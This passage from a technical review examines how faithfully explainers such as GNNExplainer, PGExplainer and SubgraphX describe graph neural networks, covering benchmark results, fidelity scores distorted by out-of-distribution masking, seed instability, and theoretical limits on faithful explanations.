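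Longa and colleagues also found that GNNs often learn the pattern for one class and predict the other by default, which they call laziness. On Grid-House, a network can look for a grid and a house together and choose the other class whenever it doesn't find both. PGExplainer's results for MinCutPool fit this account. For graphs with both motifs, plausibility was 0.97 and fidelity was 0.66. For graphs with only one, plausibility was 0.98 but fidelity was about zero, which means the explainer found the motif people expected even though it had little to do with the prediction.

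House-Color offers a neater comparison because its two classes differ only in colour, so neither should be harder to explain. On the GCN, Grad-CAM had a plausibility of 0.93 for green houses and 0.14 for blue ones. On the GAT, it had 0.49 for green and 0.76 for blue. Longa and colleagues conclude from patterns like this that some networks learned to recognise green houses and others blue ones. Whether Grad-CAM seems to suit GCNs or GATs better therefore depends on which colour of house it is tested on.

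### Limits of the comparison

GAT and GraphSAGE never reached the required accuracy on Grid, Grid-House or Stars, so they were left out of three of the four graph datasets. GAT was also left out of BA-Shapes. House-Color is therefore the only dataset on which all eight architectures can be compared. The failures on the graph datasets would be expected if every node there had the same features. GraphSAGE's averaging would then give every node the same value, and so would a GAT, because its attention weights add up to 1.

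The networks also differed in size, because Longa and colleagues looked for the simplest configuration of each architecture that was accurate enough. On Grid-House, the GCN had four message-passing layers of 60 units and the GIN had two layers of 30. A difference in their scores could reflect depth as much as how each layer combines messages.

To compare all the explainers on the same scale, Longa and colleagues converted edge masks to node masks by giving each node the average weight of its edges. This can distort a good explanation. Suppose an explainer correctly gives a weight of 1 to the edges of a motif and to the edge that attaches it to the rest of the graph, and 0 to everything else. A motif node with two motif edges and one irrelevant edge would get 0.67. A node outside the motif whose only edge is the attaching one would get 1, so it would rank above the motif node, which lowers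 the plausibility score.

The overall results are averages of ranks, and each rank uses only the class that the explainer explained best. Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so losing by 0.01 lowers an explainer's rank as much as losing by 0.50 if no other result falls in between. Using only the best class also leaves out failures such as PGExplainer's 0.03 for blue houses. The rankings are useful for choosing which explainers to try first, but the scores for each dataset and class are better evidence of how an explainer behaves.

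### GNNExplainer on random graphs

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) studied one explainer in more detail. They trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to four layers to distinguish Barabási–Albert graphs, which have hubs, from Erdős–Rényi graphs, whose edges join nodes at random. Every network reached 100% accuracy.

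Each node had four features: its degree (number of edges), the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are joined to each other) and its core number. A node's core number is the largest k for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k neighbours. GNNExplainer's feature mask then estimated how much each feature mattered.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to be the most important feature, because the distribution of degrees is the main theoretical difference between the two kinds of graph. Neighbour degree and core number were often at least as important, and the ranking changed with the architecture and the number of layers. GIN's importances varied most from graph to graph. Only the clustering coefficient behaved as expected, with low importance throughout.

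They treat the mismatch with theory as evidence against GNNExplainer, but the networks may have relied on those features. Each graph had 300 nodes and about three edges per node, so the average degree was about 6 in both classes. Because the networks averaged over all nodes before classifying, raw degree would hardly have separated the classes. Neighbour degree would have separated them, since hubs in Barabási–Albert graphs are neighbours of many nodes and raise the average.

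Core number is an even stronger clue. In these Barabási–Albert graphs, each new node joins with three edges, so nearly every node has core number 3. In Erdős–Rényi graphs of the same density, the core number varies and is often 4. A network could easily tell the graphs apart by core number, and if it did, an explainer that reported this would be correct.

More troublingly, when Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov changed only the random seed used to initialise the GNN, accuracy stayed perfect but the feature importances changed, sometimes drastically. Changing the embedding size also altered the importances. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the GNNs had to distinguish randomised versions of four real networks, including those of US airports and human protein interactions. These versions preserved different amounts of the original structure, from just the number of edges to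 the correlations between neighbours' degrees.

A new seed might lead the network to a different solution, or it might lead GNNExplainer to a different mask. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that either or both could be responsible, and their experiments don't separate the two. Either way, one trained GIN can't support a claim about GINs in general, because another seed could give a different answer.

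Explanation scores are also hard to compare across architectures when some of the networks give the same answer for every input. In a bachelor's thesis, *Influence of graph neural network architecture on explainability of protein-protein interaction networks*, Janczak (2024) trained GINs, GCNs and GraphSAGE networks ten times each on cancer data and explained them with a tool based on GNNExplainer. When random noise replaced the supposedly unimportant features, the prediction stayed the same 88% of the time for GIN, 77% for the GCN and 90% for GraphSAGE. Janczak concludes that the tool generalises well. However, average accuracy was 69% for GIN, 61% for the GCN and 87% for GraphSAGE, and some GINs and GCNs gave the same answer for every input. Noise cannot change the prediction of such a network, so any explanation of it gets a perfect score.

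### The same explanation can help one architecture and harm another

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, evaluate explanations by using them to train new networks. They reason that if an explanation identifies the real cause of a label, a network that concentrates on it should do better on data unlike its training data. They train a GNN, run an explainer on it and find the connected subgraph that the explainer marks most often. They then train a new GNN with a penalty for sensitivity to nodes outside that subgraph, and test it on graphs that differ from the training set in some property, such as molecular weight.

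The score is the percentage change in accuracy compared with an ordinary GNN:

$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \mathrm{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%.$$

If guidance raises accuracy on the new data from 0.80 to 0.84, for example, the score is 5%. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks across eight explainers, four architectures (GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN), two synthetic datasets and two molecular datasets.

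Zhang and colleagues' most useful result for comparing architectures comes from guiding all four with the expected explanations, which were based on the planted motifs or on chemists' knowledge. GATs showed the largest and most consistent gains. On one of the molecular datasets, guidance made GINs worse in two of the four tests. Every architecture received the same explanations, and none came from an explainer, so an explainer could not have caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GIN may rely on structure that the guidance disrupts, or that the chemists' annotations may be incomplete.

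An explainer could therefore score low on GIN because of how GIN responds to guidance, even if the explanation was good. The expected explanation's score on GIN is a better baseline than the explainer's score on a GAT.

With GATs, the expected explanations led to larger gains than any of the eight explainers in the two settings that Zhang and colleagues present in detail. On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero, mostly because of the procedure. The most common subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node as important and the guidance had no effect. The score also measures whether an explanation identifies what causes the label in the data, not what the original network used. An explainer that faithfully showed a network's reliance on an irrelevant pattern would therefore score badly.

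### Separating the explainer from the model

An experiment could separate these influences by changing one thing at a time. Running the explainer repeatedly on the same trained network, with different seeds, would show how much of the variation comes from the explainer. Retraining the network with different seeds, on the same architecture and data, would add the variation due to training. A difference between architectures would be meaningful only if it were clearly larger than both sources of variation.

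None of the studies described here reports all these steps. Longa and colleagues list a single configuration and accuracy for each architecture and dataset, so we can't tell how much their rankings would change with another training run. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov retrained their networks but didn't isolate the effect of the explainer's own randomness. Janczak trained ten networks of each type, but the networks differed too much in accuracy for a fair comparison.

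A bank that replaces its GCN with a GAT could run its explainer several times on the new model and check whether the same transactions rank highest each time. If they don't, the explainer is unstable on that model. If the explanations are stable across runs but change when the GAT is retrained, the bank should treat them as describing one particular trained network, and generate and check them again after every update.

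## How much fidelity is lost, and can the loss be measured?

General-purpose explainers can misdescribe a GNN for two reasons. They replace a complicated model with something simpler, such as a linear formula or a short list of edges, and they study the model by running it on altered graphs that may look nothing like its training data. Users can measure the error from simplifying and often reduce it. Altered graphs are a bigger problem because most fidelity scores also rely on them, so they can make both an explanation and its score unreliable.

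### The cost of simplifying

For the earlier molecule with two nitro groups, the GNN gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 when one or both groups are present and 0.1 when neither is. The linear formula that best fits these four cases starts at 0.3 and adds 0.4 for each group. It predicts 0.3 with neither group, 0.7 with either one and 1.1 with both, so it is off by 0.2 in all four cases, and its last prediction is above 1, the maximum for a probability.

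Anyone who can query the GNN can find this error by comparing the formula's outputs with the GNN's. They can remove it with a longer formula that starts at 0.1, adds 0.8 for each group and subtracts 0.8 when both are present. Masks lose information when the explainer drops low-weight edges. If ten dropped edges each raised the probability by 0.02, the explanation leaves out 0.2 of the probability.

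The GNN's output of 0.1 is more doubtful than the formula. The explainer obtained it by removing both nitro groups and running the GNN on the rest of the molecule. If no molecule in the training data looked like that, the GNN was never trained to give a sensible answer for it, and a formula that reproduces the 0.1 perfectly only matches the GNN's behaviour on an input unlike its training data.

### What happens when a GNN runs on a cut-up graph

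In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual fidelity scores depend on an impractical assumption, that the GNN can predict accurately on an explanation alone or on a graph with the explanation removed. Their example is MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The nitro group that makes a molecule mutagenic has only two bonds, while a molecule in the dataset has about 20.

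The score can go wrong as follows:

1. Developers train the GNN on whole molecules.
2. To compute Fid−, someone deletes everything except the explanation and runs the GNN on the fragment.
3. The GNN returns a probability, as it would for any input, but the fragment is far smaller than anything in its training data.
4. The score attributes the whole change in probability to the missing atoms and bonds, although some of it may come from the fragment's unusual size or shape.

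A toy GNN shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it computes a score by adding 3 for each nitro group and 0.1 for each atom, then subtracting 3, and applies a sigmoid to get the probability of "mutagenic". A 20-atom molecule with one nitro group scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, a probability of 0.88. A 20-atom molecule without one scores 2 − 3 = −1, a probability of 0.27. If every molecule in the training data has about 20 atoms, only the nitro group separates the two classes, and an explainer that marks that group is correct.

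The nitro group alone has three atoms and scores 3 + 0.3 − 3 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.57. Fid− is therefore 0.88 − 0.57 = 0.31, which is mediocre even though the explanation is good.

Bad explanations can also score well. For the molecule without a nitro group, the toy GNN gives "not mutagenic" a probability of 0.73. Any three of its atoms score 0.3 − 3 = −2.7, which raises that probability to 0.94 and gives a Fid− of −0.21. By this measure, three atoms picked at random support the prediction better than the whole molecule. An explainer that searches for the smallest set of atoms that preserves the prediction would accept any of these sets.

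### GraphXAI and large explanations

In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) used their benchmarking library, GraphXAI, to test eight explainers: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer, SubgraphX and four gradient-based methods. The GNNs were three-layer GINs and GCNs, and many of the test graphs came from a generator that plants a known explanation.

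To score an explanation, they kept only the top 25% of nodes, edges or features and compared the GNN's class probabilities before and after:

$$\mathrm{GEF} = 1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(f(S)\,\|\,f(S'))\big).$$

Here f(S) and f(S′) are the class probabilities on the original and masked inputs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. GEF stands for "graph explanation faithfulness", but a higher value means a less faithful explanation. It is 0 when the probabilities don't change and approaches 1 as they move apart. With two classes, if the predicted class's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85, GEF is only 0.01, but if it falls to 0.15, GEF is 0.75.

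When the planted explanation was a house, the eight explainers averaged 0.7476 (higher is worse), so a typical explanation fell far short of preserving the prediction. With triangles, the score was 59.98% lower, or about 0.30. That is still not good, since it corresponds to a fall from 0.90 to about 0.50 in the two-class example.

The 25% limit may have contributed to this gap. In a neighbourhood of 12 nodes, the top quarter is three nodes, which is enough for a triangle but not for a five-node house. Masking may also have made the GNNs' predictions less reliable. Scoring the planted house the same way would help separate these causes from the explainers' own errors. If the house also scored about 0.75, a perfect explainer would have scored no better.

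Some comparisons within the benchmark are more informative because the masking is the same for every method. On the generated node-classification datasets, SubgraphX's unfaithfulness was 64.80% lower than that of the other explainers on average. For node-feature explanations, the best method beat random explanations by only 0.001. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the explainers were more faithful on synthetic graphs than on real ones, so success on planted motifs may not carry over to applications.

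### GNNX-Bench and explanations that keep changing

*GNNX-Bench* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared seven explainers that try to preserve a prediction and four that look for a small change that would reverse it. For the first group, it measured the share of graphs whose predicted class stayed the same when the GNN saw only the explanation.

No method performed best on every dataset. RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal reliably changes the prediction, did very well on MUTAG but poorly on datasets of film collaborations and of movie-review sentences. Adding edges to an explanation sometimes lowered its score, because an edge's effect depends on which other edges the explanation already contains.

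They also ran each explainer three times on the same GCN with different random seeds, then applied it to a GAT, a GIN and a GraphSAGE network. They compared ten-edge explanations using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives the average index over the three pairs of seeds and the average over the three other architectures, each compared with the GCN.

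| Dataset | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| MUTAG | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| IMDB-B (films) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| AIDS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

On IMDB-B, two GNNExplainer runs on the same network shared only about three of their ten edges. Changing the architecture made almost no further difference on five of the six datasets, so most of the apparent differences between architectures could come from GNNExplainer's randomness. RCExplainer's explanations changed much more with the architecture than with the seed, which suggests that they depended on the network. Two networks that rely on different evidence should get different explanations, so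 low agreement between architectures is not necessarily a weakness, though Kosan and colleagues count it as one.

The edges GNNExplainer selected changed from run to run, but its sufficiency scores stayed about the same. Evidently, many different subgraphs can preserve a prediction equally well, so a good score doesn't show that the GNN relied on the selected edges.

Kosan and colleagues also removed the explanations from the graphs and retrained the GNN on what remained. The new GNN could perform about as well as the original, which they take as evidence that the explanations captured only some of the useful signals in the data. The result is weaker evidence about the original GNN, since the new one could have learned to use signals that the original ignored.

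Among the explainers that look for reversals, RCExplainer failed to reverse the prediction for about 90% of the graphs in AIDS, a dataset of molecules tested against HIV. When such explainers do succeed on molecules, the edited graph may not be a possible molecule. Real molecules rarely consist of several disconnected pieces, but the edited graphs did so more often, which makes the explanation itself an out-of-distribution input.

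### A neutrino detector

In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) tried to explain NuGraph2, a GNN that classifies the signals, or hits, that charged particles leave in a neutrino detector. Each hit is a node, and a geometric rule called Delaunay triangulation joins nearby hits, so an edge need not have any physical meaning. NuGraph2 identifies the type of particle with 95% accuracy.

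Voetberg and colleagues tested eight versions of GNNExplainer, some of which explained only hits of one particle type, or only correct or incorrect predictions. Both Fid− and Fid+ were between 0.948 and 0.962 for all eight. The Fid+ is excellent, but the Fid− is very poor, because a value near 1 means that the prediction collapsed when the GNN saw only the explanation. They conclude that no version found a subgraph that represented the whole graph.

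They blame redundant edges, and tested this by limiting how many edges each node could have. A limit of 20 made no significant difference to NuGraph2's performance, and a limit of 12, which removed about 13% of the edges in most graphs, made it only slightly worse. This does show that some edges are dispensable.

But redundancy alone should have put both scores near 0, as it did for the molecule with two nitro groups. Nearly uniform edge weights would explain the reported pattern at least as well. In the example Voetberg and colleagues show, GNNExplainer gave nearly all edges similar importance. If every weight were 0.5, keeping the explanation and removing it would produce the same input, a graph with every edge at half strength. Fid+ and Fid− would then be equal, as they nearly are here. NuGraph2 was presumably never trained on such a graph, so its predictions could collapse in both cases.

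Running the GNN on masks with random weights would help test this. The published scores come from a single event, chosen because NuGraph2 had misclassified a particle's track. They also cover only GNNExplainer and its variants, so they don't show whether SubgraphX or a gradient method would have failed too.

### Planted answers can be wrong

Scoring an explainer against an explanation planted in the data avoids removing parts of the graph, but the GNN may not use the planted evidence. *Zorro* compares collecting the true explanation to asking a trained model what it was thinking.

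Faber and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case against careless use of planted answers, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they found:

- Bias term. A GNN that has to tell motif A from motif B can look only for B and answer "A" by default. No explainer can find motif A in its reasoning, because the GNN doesn't use it.
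- Redundant evidence. If part of a motif is enough for the correct answer, a faithful explainer has no reason to mark the rest.
- Trivial explanation. If the planted answer is close to the target node, a method that simply marks the nearest neighbours can score well without examining the GNN.

All three have occurred in practice. Longa and colleagues found lazy GNNs that relied on a default answer, and personalised PageRank performed best in tests by Amara and colleagues. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the planted house is often not the most compact explanation, because its square or triangle does about as well.

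Faber and colleagues still recommended synthetic benchmarks with known answers, provided they avoid these pitfalls, and Agarwal and colleagues designed their generator to avoid them. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) takes a similar approach with real molecules and tasks whose correct rationale is known. Careful design makes it more likely that an accurate GNN uses the planted evidence, but it can't guarantee this, because the designer controls how the labels arise, not what the network learns from them.

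*BAGEL* includes a test of whether the planted evidence has any effect. It takes nodes that the GNN misclassifies, connects each one to training nodes that have its correct label, and retrains the GNN on the altered graph. If the GNN now classifies the node correctly, the added edges, called decoys, probably made the difference, and a good explainer should mark them. If an explainer returns ten edges, including four of the five decoys, its precision is 4/10 and its recall is 4/5.

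This test gives better evidence than a planted house motif, because the prediction changed after the decoys were added. Still, two of the five decoys might have been enough to change it, and a faithful explainer that returned only those two would score badly on recall. The test also evaluates explanations of the retrained GNN rather than the one that a bank, for example, already uses.

### Keeping the test closer to the training data

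Several repairs to the fidelity scores try to avoid strange inputs. *BAGEL* uses a measure called RDT-fidelity, which keeps the features in the explanation and replaces the others with values drawn from the data:

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(X) = f(X \odot M + Z \odot (1-M))\}\big].$$

Here M is 1 for features in the explanation and 0 for the rest, and Z holds the random replacements. RDT-fidelity is the share of random draws that leave the predicted class unchanged. If the class stays the same in 80 of 100 draws, the score is about 0.8.

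*BAGEL* says that this keeps the altered inputs within the original distribution. That is true of individual values but not necessarily of their combinations. If one feature records whether an atom is carbon and another whether it is nitrogen, replacing only the second could produce an atom marked as both. RDT-fidelity also leaves the edges in place, so it can't directly measure the effect of removing them.

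Robust fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues propose, deletes fewer edges at a time. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as repeatedly deleting a random subset of the edges outside the explanation, whereas Fid− deletes all of them at once. For a molecule with 20 bonds and a two-bond explanation, Fid− leaves two bonds. Deleting each of the other 18 with a probability of 0.3 leaves about 15 bonds on average, which looks much more like a molecule. The robust version of Fid+ similarly deletes only some of the explanation's edges.

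Zheng and colleagues report that their scores agree better with planted answers than the standard scores do, and prove that they resist the shift away from the training data in a wide range of scenarios. Computing robust fidelity also doesn't require changing the GNN, so a user who can only send it graphs can still get the score. However, a molecule missing five random bonds is still unusual, and deleting fewer edges makes the test easier to pass. If the GNN relies on one unmarked bond, robust fidelity leaves that bond in place in 70% of the draws.

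*GInX-Eval* instead fine-tunes the GNN on the cut-up graphs before measuring its performance, so that they are no longer out of distribution. It also scores the planted explanation, a random one and the planted explanation with its weights reversed, as reference points for the explainers' results.

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, and *GInX-Eval* proposes the procedure for validating explainers, not for everyday use. Fine-tuning also changes the model under study. If an explainer marks one of two redundant nitro groups, the fine-tuned GNN can learn to rely entirely on the other, so the marked group will look unimportant even if the original GNN relied on it.

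The choice of measure can change which explainers look good, so a recommendation based on one fidelity score may not hold for another. Gradient methods did poorly under *GInX-Eval*, but simple gradients beat GNNExplainer on both fidelity scores in Akkas's tests. The tasks and networks also differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### Why the scores are not interchangeable

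Azzolin and colleagues put most of these scores into a single formula. For an explanation R of a graph G, the degree of sufficiency is

$$\mathrm{Suf}_{d,p}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p}\big[d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)\big].$$

G′ is an altered graph that still contains R, p determines which altered graphs the test uses, and d measures how much the prediction changes. In this raw form, lower is better. Necessity has the same formula, except that G′ keeps the rest of the graph and alters the explanation. Choosing p and d gives the familiar scores:

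| Sufficiency score | How it alters the graph | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Sets features outside the explanation to zero | KL divergence between class probabilities |
| Fid− | Deletes all edges outside the explanation and sets features there to zero | Change in the predicted class's probability |
| Robust Fid− | Deletes random edges outside the explanation | Change in the predicted class's probability |
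| Probability of sufficiency | Multiplies parts outside the explanation by their relevance scores | Whether the predicted class changes |

They prove that, for some GNNs and graphs, the same explanation can get scores that differ by as much as d allows under two choices of p. An explanation could therefore be perfect under one choice and worthless under the other. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, so they also measured how often it does.

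Three GNNs that produce their own explanations, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, were scored on sufficiency, rescaled so that the best possible score is 100. When the test replaced the rest of the graph with part of another graph and removed random edges, LECI scored 81, GSAT 78 and CIGA 65. When it only deleted edges outside the explanation, LECI scored 82, GSAT 84 and CIGA 73. GSAT overtook LECI, but their scores were so close that the reversal could be due to random variation between training runs. CIGA's eight-point rise is better evidence that the choice of test matters, though its scores also varied by six or seven points between runs.

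Azzolin and colleagues found a more systematic fault in Fid+. They proved that it never depends on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. Suppose a one-layer GNN classifies the first node in a long row, so only the edge to the second node can matter. One explainer marks that edge, and another marks every edge in the row. Removing either explanation cuts the first node off from its neighbour, so both get the same Fid+.

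Robust Fid+ also fails to penalize explanations padded with irrelevant edges. Suppose an explanation contains one relevant edge. If the test deletes each edge in the explanation with a probability of 0.3, the relevant edge disappears in 30% of the draws, however many irrelevant edges surround it. The proposed solution is to delete a fixed number of edges. If the test deletes one edge at random, it removes the relevant edge half the time from a two-edge explanation but only a tenth of the time from a ten-edge one, so padding lowers the score.

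When the explanation in an experiment with GSAT was enlarged from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new measure fell from 54 to 34. Reporting the explanation's size next to its fidelity, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, partly guards against the same problem.

### Perfect faithfulness can be useless

For some GNNs, even an explanation with no error reveals nothing about what the model learned. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation alters it. An explanation that meets both conditions is strictly faithful.

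Their theorem concerns injective GNNs, which never turn two different inputs into the same representation. A GNN needs this property to distinguish graphs as well as the classical test that GIN's designers took as their standard. For binary classification by an injective GNN with L layers, they prove that:

- in node classification where messages come only from neighbours, an explanation is strictly faithful if and only if it is the target node's entire L-step neighbourhood;
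- in graph classification, an explanation is strictly faithful if and only if it is the entire graph.

The result assumes that the tests can remove parts of a graph but not add new ones, and that they measure changes in probability rather than only in the predicted class.

Suppose an explanation leaves out one edge in the target node's neighbourhood. Deleting that edge changes a message, and an injective GNN with L layers passes the difference on to its output, even if the probability changes by only a millionth. The explanation is therefore not strictly sufficient. Edges more than L steps away can't affect the output, so strict necessity excludes them, and only the full neighbourhood meets both conditions.

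This argument does not depend on the learned weights. If one injective GNN relied heavily on nitro groups and another on carbon rings, the strictly faithful explanation of any molecule would still be the whole molecule for both.

Useful explanations are possible despite the theorem. Azzolin and colleagues point out that one can look for a smaller explanation that is faithful enough rather than strictly faithful. The theorem also doesn't apply to the many GNNs that aren't injective, including those that average neighbours' features, or to GNNs whose classifier receives only the explanation. But for a model like GIN, an informative explanation will have some error, and the user has to decide how much to accept.

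### Can users still measure the error and live with it?

Ribeiro and colleagues argued that users can measure an explanation's faithfulness and trade it against simplicity. Some evidence supports such measurements. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared a combined score for necessity and sufficiency with accuracy against planted answers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a dataset of mutagenic molecules. The two measures' rankings of explanation methods had strong positive correlations, and the paper concludes that the combined score can be used to evaluate explanations on datasets without planted answers.

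*Towards a Rigorous Theoretical Analysis and Evaluation of GNN Explanations* (2021) derives upper limits on unfaithfulness and checks them against measured values for nine explanation methods. If a limit is tight, a user knows in advance how unfaithful an explanation can be.

These results support using fidelity to choose between explainers for the same GNN when the explanations are the same size and the graph is altered in the same way. They give less support to the claim that a particular explanation is accurate. Agreement with planted answers supports that claim only if the GNN uses the planted evidence. A method can rank first and still be poor, as the GraphXAI averages suggest, and a limit on one unfaithfulness score is weak evidence of how the explanation would score on another.

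The defence therefore works well for the error from simplifying, which users can measure by comparing a surrogate's outputs with the GNN's. It is weaker for the error from altered graphs, because the size of that error depends on which alterations the user considers fair. If a bank tells a regulator that its explanations are "95% faithful", the regulator can't interpret the figure without knowing how the bank altered the graphs and measured the change. Azzolin and colleagues argue that banks and other providers should have to disclose these details, since they could choose the settings that make their explanations look best.

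The bank could make its report more informative by also scoring random explanations of the same size. For the toy GNN's non-mutagenic molecule, any three atoms get a Fid− of −0.21, so the comparison would show that this excellent score did not depend on the explainer.

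## When does an explanation describe the explainer and not the model?

Suppose a model outputs 1 if edge a or edge b is present and 0 if neither is. The input graph contains both edges, so the output is 1. Three common ways of scoring the edges give three different answers:

- Removing one edge at a time gives each edge a score of 0, because the remaining edge keeps the output at 1.
- Shapley values give each edge 1/2. The first edge to join raises the output from 0 to 1, and each edge comes first in half of the orders.
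- A mask with a small size penalty keeps one edge and drops the other. If the penalty is 0.1 per edge, keeping both costs 0.2 and keeping either one costs 0.1.

The penalty is the same whether the mask keeps a or b, so the mask's random starting weights determine which edge survives. Let a and b also stand for the two weights, and let the output for fractional weights be $f = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$. If a starts at 0.6 and b at 0.5, the output is 0.8. The loss, −log f, falls at a rate of 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63 as a rises, but only 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 as b rises, so the gap between them widens. Once a passes about 0.9, raising b would reduce the loss by less than it would add to the penalty, so gradient descent pushes b towards 0. If the starting weights were swapped, the explainer would return b instead.

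None of the three answers is wrong about the model. They differ because each method answers a different question. A comparison with a model that needs both edges shows this.

| Question | Either edge is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the output fall without this edge? | a: 0, b: 0 | a: 1, b: 1 |
| How much does this edge add on average? | a: 1/2, b: 1/2 | a: 1/2, b: 1/2 |
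| What is the smallest subgraph that keeps the output? | a alone or b alone | a and b |

A reader who doesn't know which question an explainer answers can easily misread its output. They may take two scores of 0 as evidence that neither edge matters, or a mask showing only a as evidence that b doesn't matter.

### Scoring edges separately

Vu and Thai object that many explainers treat a prediction as a sum of separate contributions. They prove this for GNNExplainer and the simplest gradient method, and argue that such explanations can be poor because a GNN combines its inputs nonlinearly. In the two-edge example, the gradient is 0 for both edges when both weights are 1, and removing one edge at a time also gives 0 for each.

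One remedy is to score groups of edges. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, point out that a nitro group can contribute more than the sum of its bonds. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into groups built around the nodes with the most edges. It then removes each group and each edge between groups, and records how far the GNN's output falls.

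SeeExplainer accounts for joint effects within a group but not between groups. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, removing one doesn't change the prediction. SeeExplainer also forms its groups from the graph alone, without running the GNN, so two GNNs that combine atoms in different ways would get the same groups.

Another remedy is to build the explanation one edge at a time. In *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) train a network to do this, rewarding it for what each new edge adds to the edges already chosen. In one mutagenic molecule, their method marked two nitro groups, while the six explainers they compared it with each marked at most one.

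It is hard to say which explanation was right. If one group had been enough to produce the full probability, the other would have earned almost no reward, so finding both suggests that the GNN used both. But Wang and colleagues observe that their method picks edges at random once it has found the most influential ones.

### Size limits

A size limit can make an explainer leave out evidence that the model certainly used. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) trained a GNN on star-shaped graphs, each with a centre and 6 to 12 coloured edges. Given two colours, x and y, the GNN had to predict whether the x edges outnumbered the y edges. It was right every time, so it must have counted all the edges of both colours.

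GNNExplainer found only 16.8% of the relevant edges, although every edge it marked was relevant. In a star with four x edges and two y edges, a single x edge gives the same prediction as the full star because x edges still outnumber y edges, so the smallest sufficient explanation has one edge. If x edges don't outnumber y edges, even an empty graph gives the same prediction.

A better search wouldn't have helped. Erasure search, which looks directly for the largest set of edges that can be removed without changing the prediction, found 16.7%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the problem hindsight bias. An explainer that fits a mask to one known prediction can find a smaller basis for that prediction than the one the model used.

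The same bias seems to appear in a three-layer GNN that answers questions about a set of documents. Removing all the edges in the bottom layer cut accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, yet GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer only 4.3% of its total attribution. Deleting a whole layer's edges is a drastic change, so these drops in accuracy are only a rough guide to how much the model relied on each layer, but the mismatch is large.

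A fixed size can also be too small to preserve the prediction. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports that, when one explainer had to return six edges, 66% of its explanations for top nodes led the GNN to predict a different label. The paper recommends checking the label on the final subgraph and, if it has changed, moving on to the next-best explanation. This check takes little compute and requires only the ability to query the model.

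### Connected subgraphs

Requiring an explanation to be connected can add edges the model didn't need, such as the path between two distant nitro groups. The explanation doesn't show that those edges are there only to join the groups.

Some methods restrict the shape of the explanation further. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) looks for small, connected subgraphs without cycles, so that people can work through the prediction themselves. Such an explanation cannot include a complete carbon ring or a whole house motif from BA-Shapes, even if the GNN relies on that structure.

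### Linear and Bayesian surrogates

A surrogate can show only effects that its formula can express, and the effects it shows also depend on the samples used to fit it. Suppose LIME fits a linear formula to the two-edge model. If it samples all four combinations of edges and weights them equally, the best formula is 0.25 plus 0.5 for each edge. If it samples only the graphs with at most one edge missing, the output is always 1, and the best formula gives each edge 0. Changing only which graphs count as "near" the input therefore changes LIME's answer from the Shapley values to the result of removing one edge at a time.

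A Bayesian network can represent "a or b" exactly. If a and b are two nodes instead of two edges, and PGM-Explainer perturbs each with probability 0.5, the prediction changes only when the explainer perturbs both. The probability of a change is therefore 1/2 if it perturbs the first node and 0 if it does not. The explainer can detect this dependence and draw an arrow from each node to the prediction.

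But PGM-Explainer can also miss nodes that affect the prediction. Suppose the prediction for a whole graph changes when exactly one of two nodes is perturbed. If each node is perturbed with probability 0.5, the probability of a change is 0.5 whether or not the first node is perturbed, and the same is true of the second. Each node therefore appears independent of the prediction, and the explainer's pairwise tests discard both. With a perturbation probability of 0.3, the same tests would find them, since the probability of a change would be 0.7 with the first node perturbed and 0.3 without.

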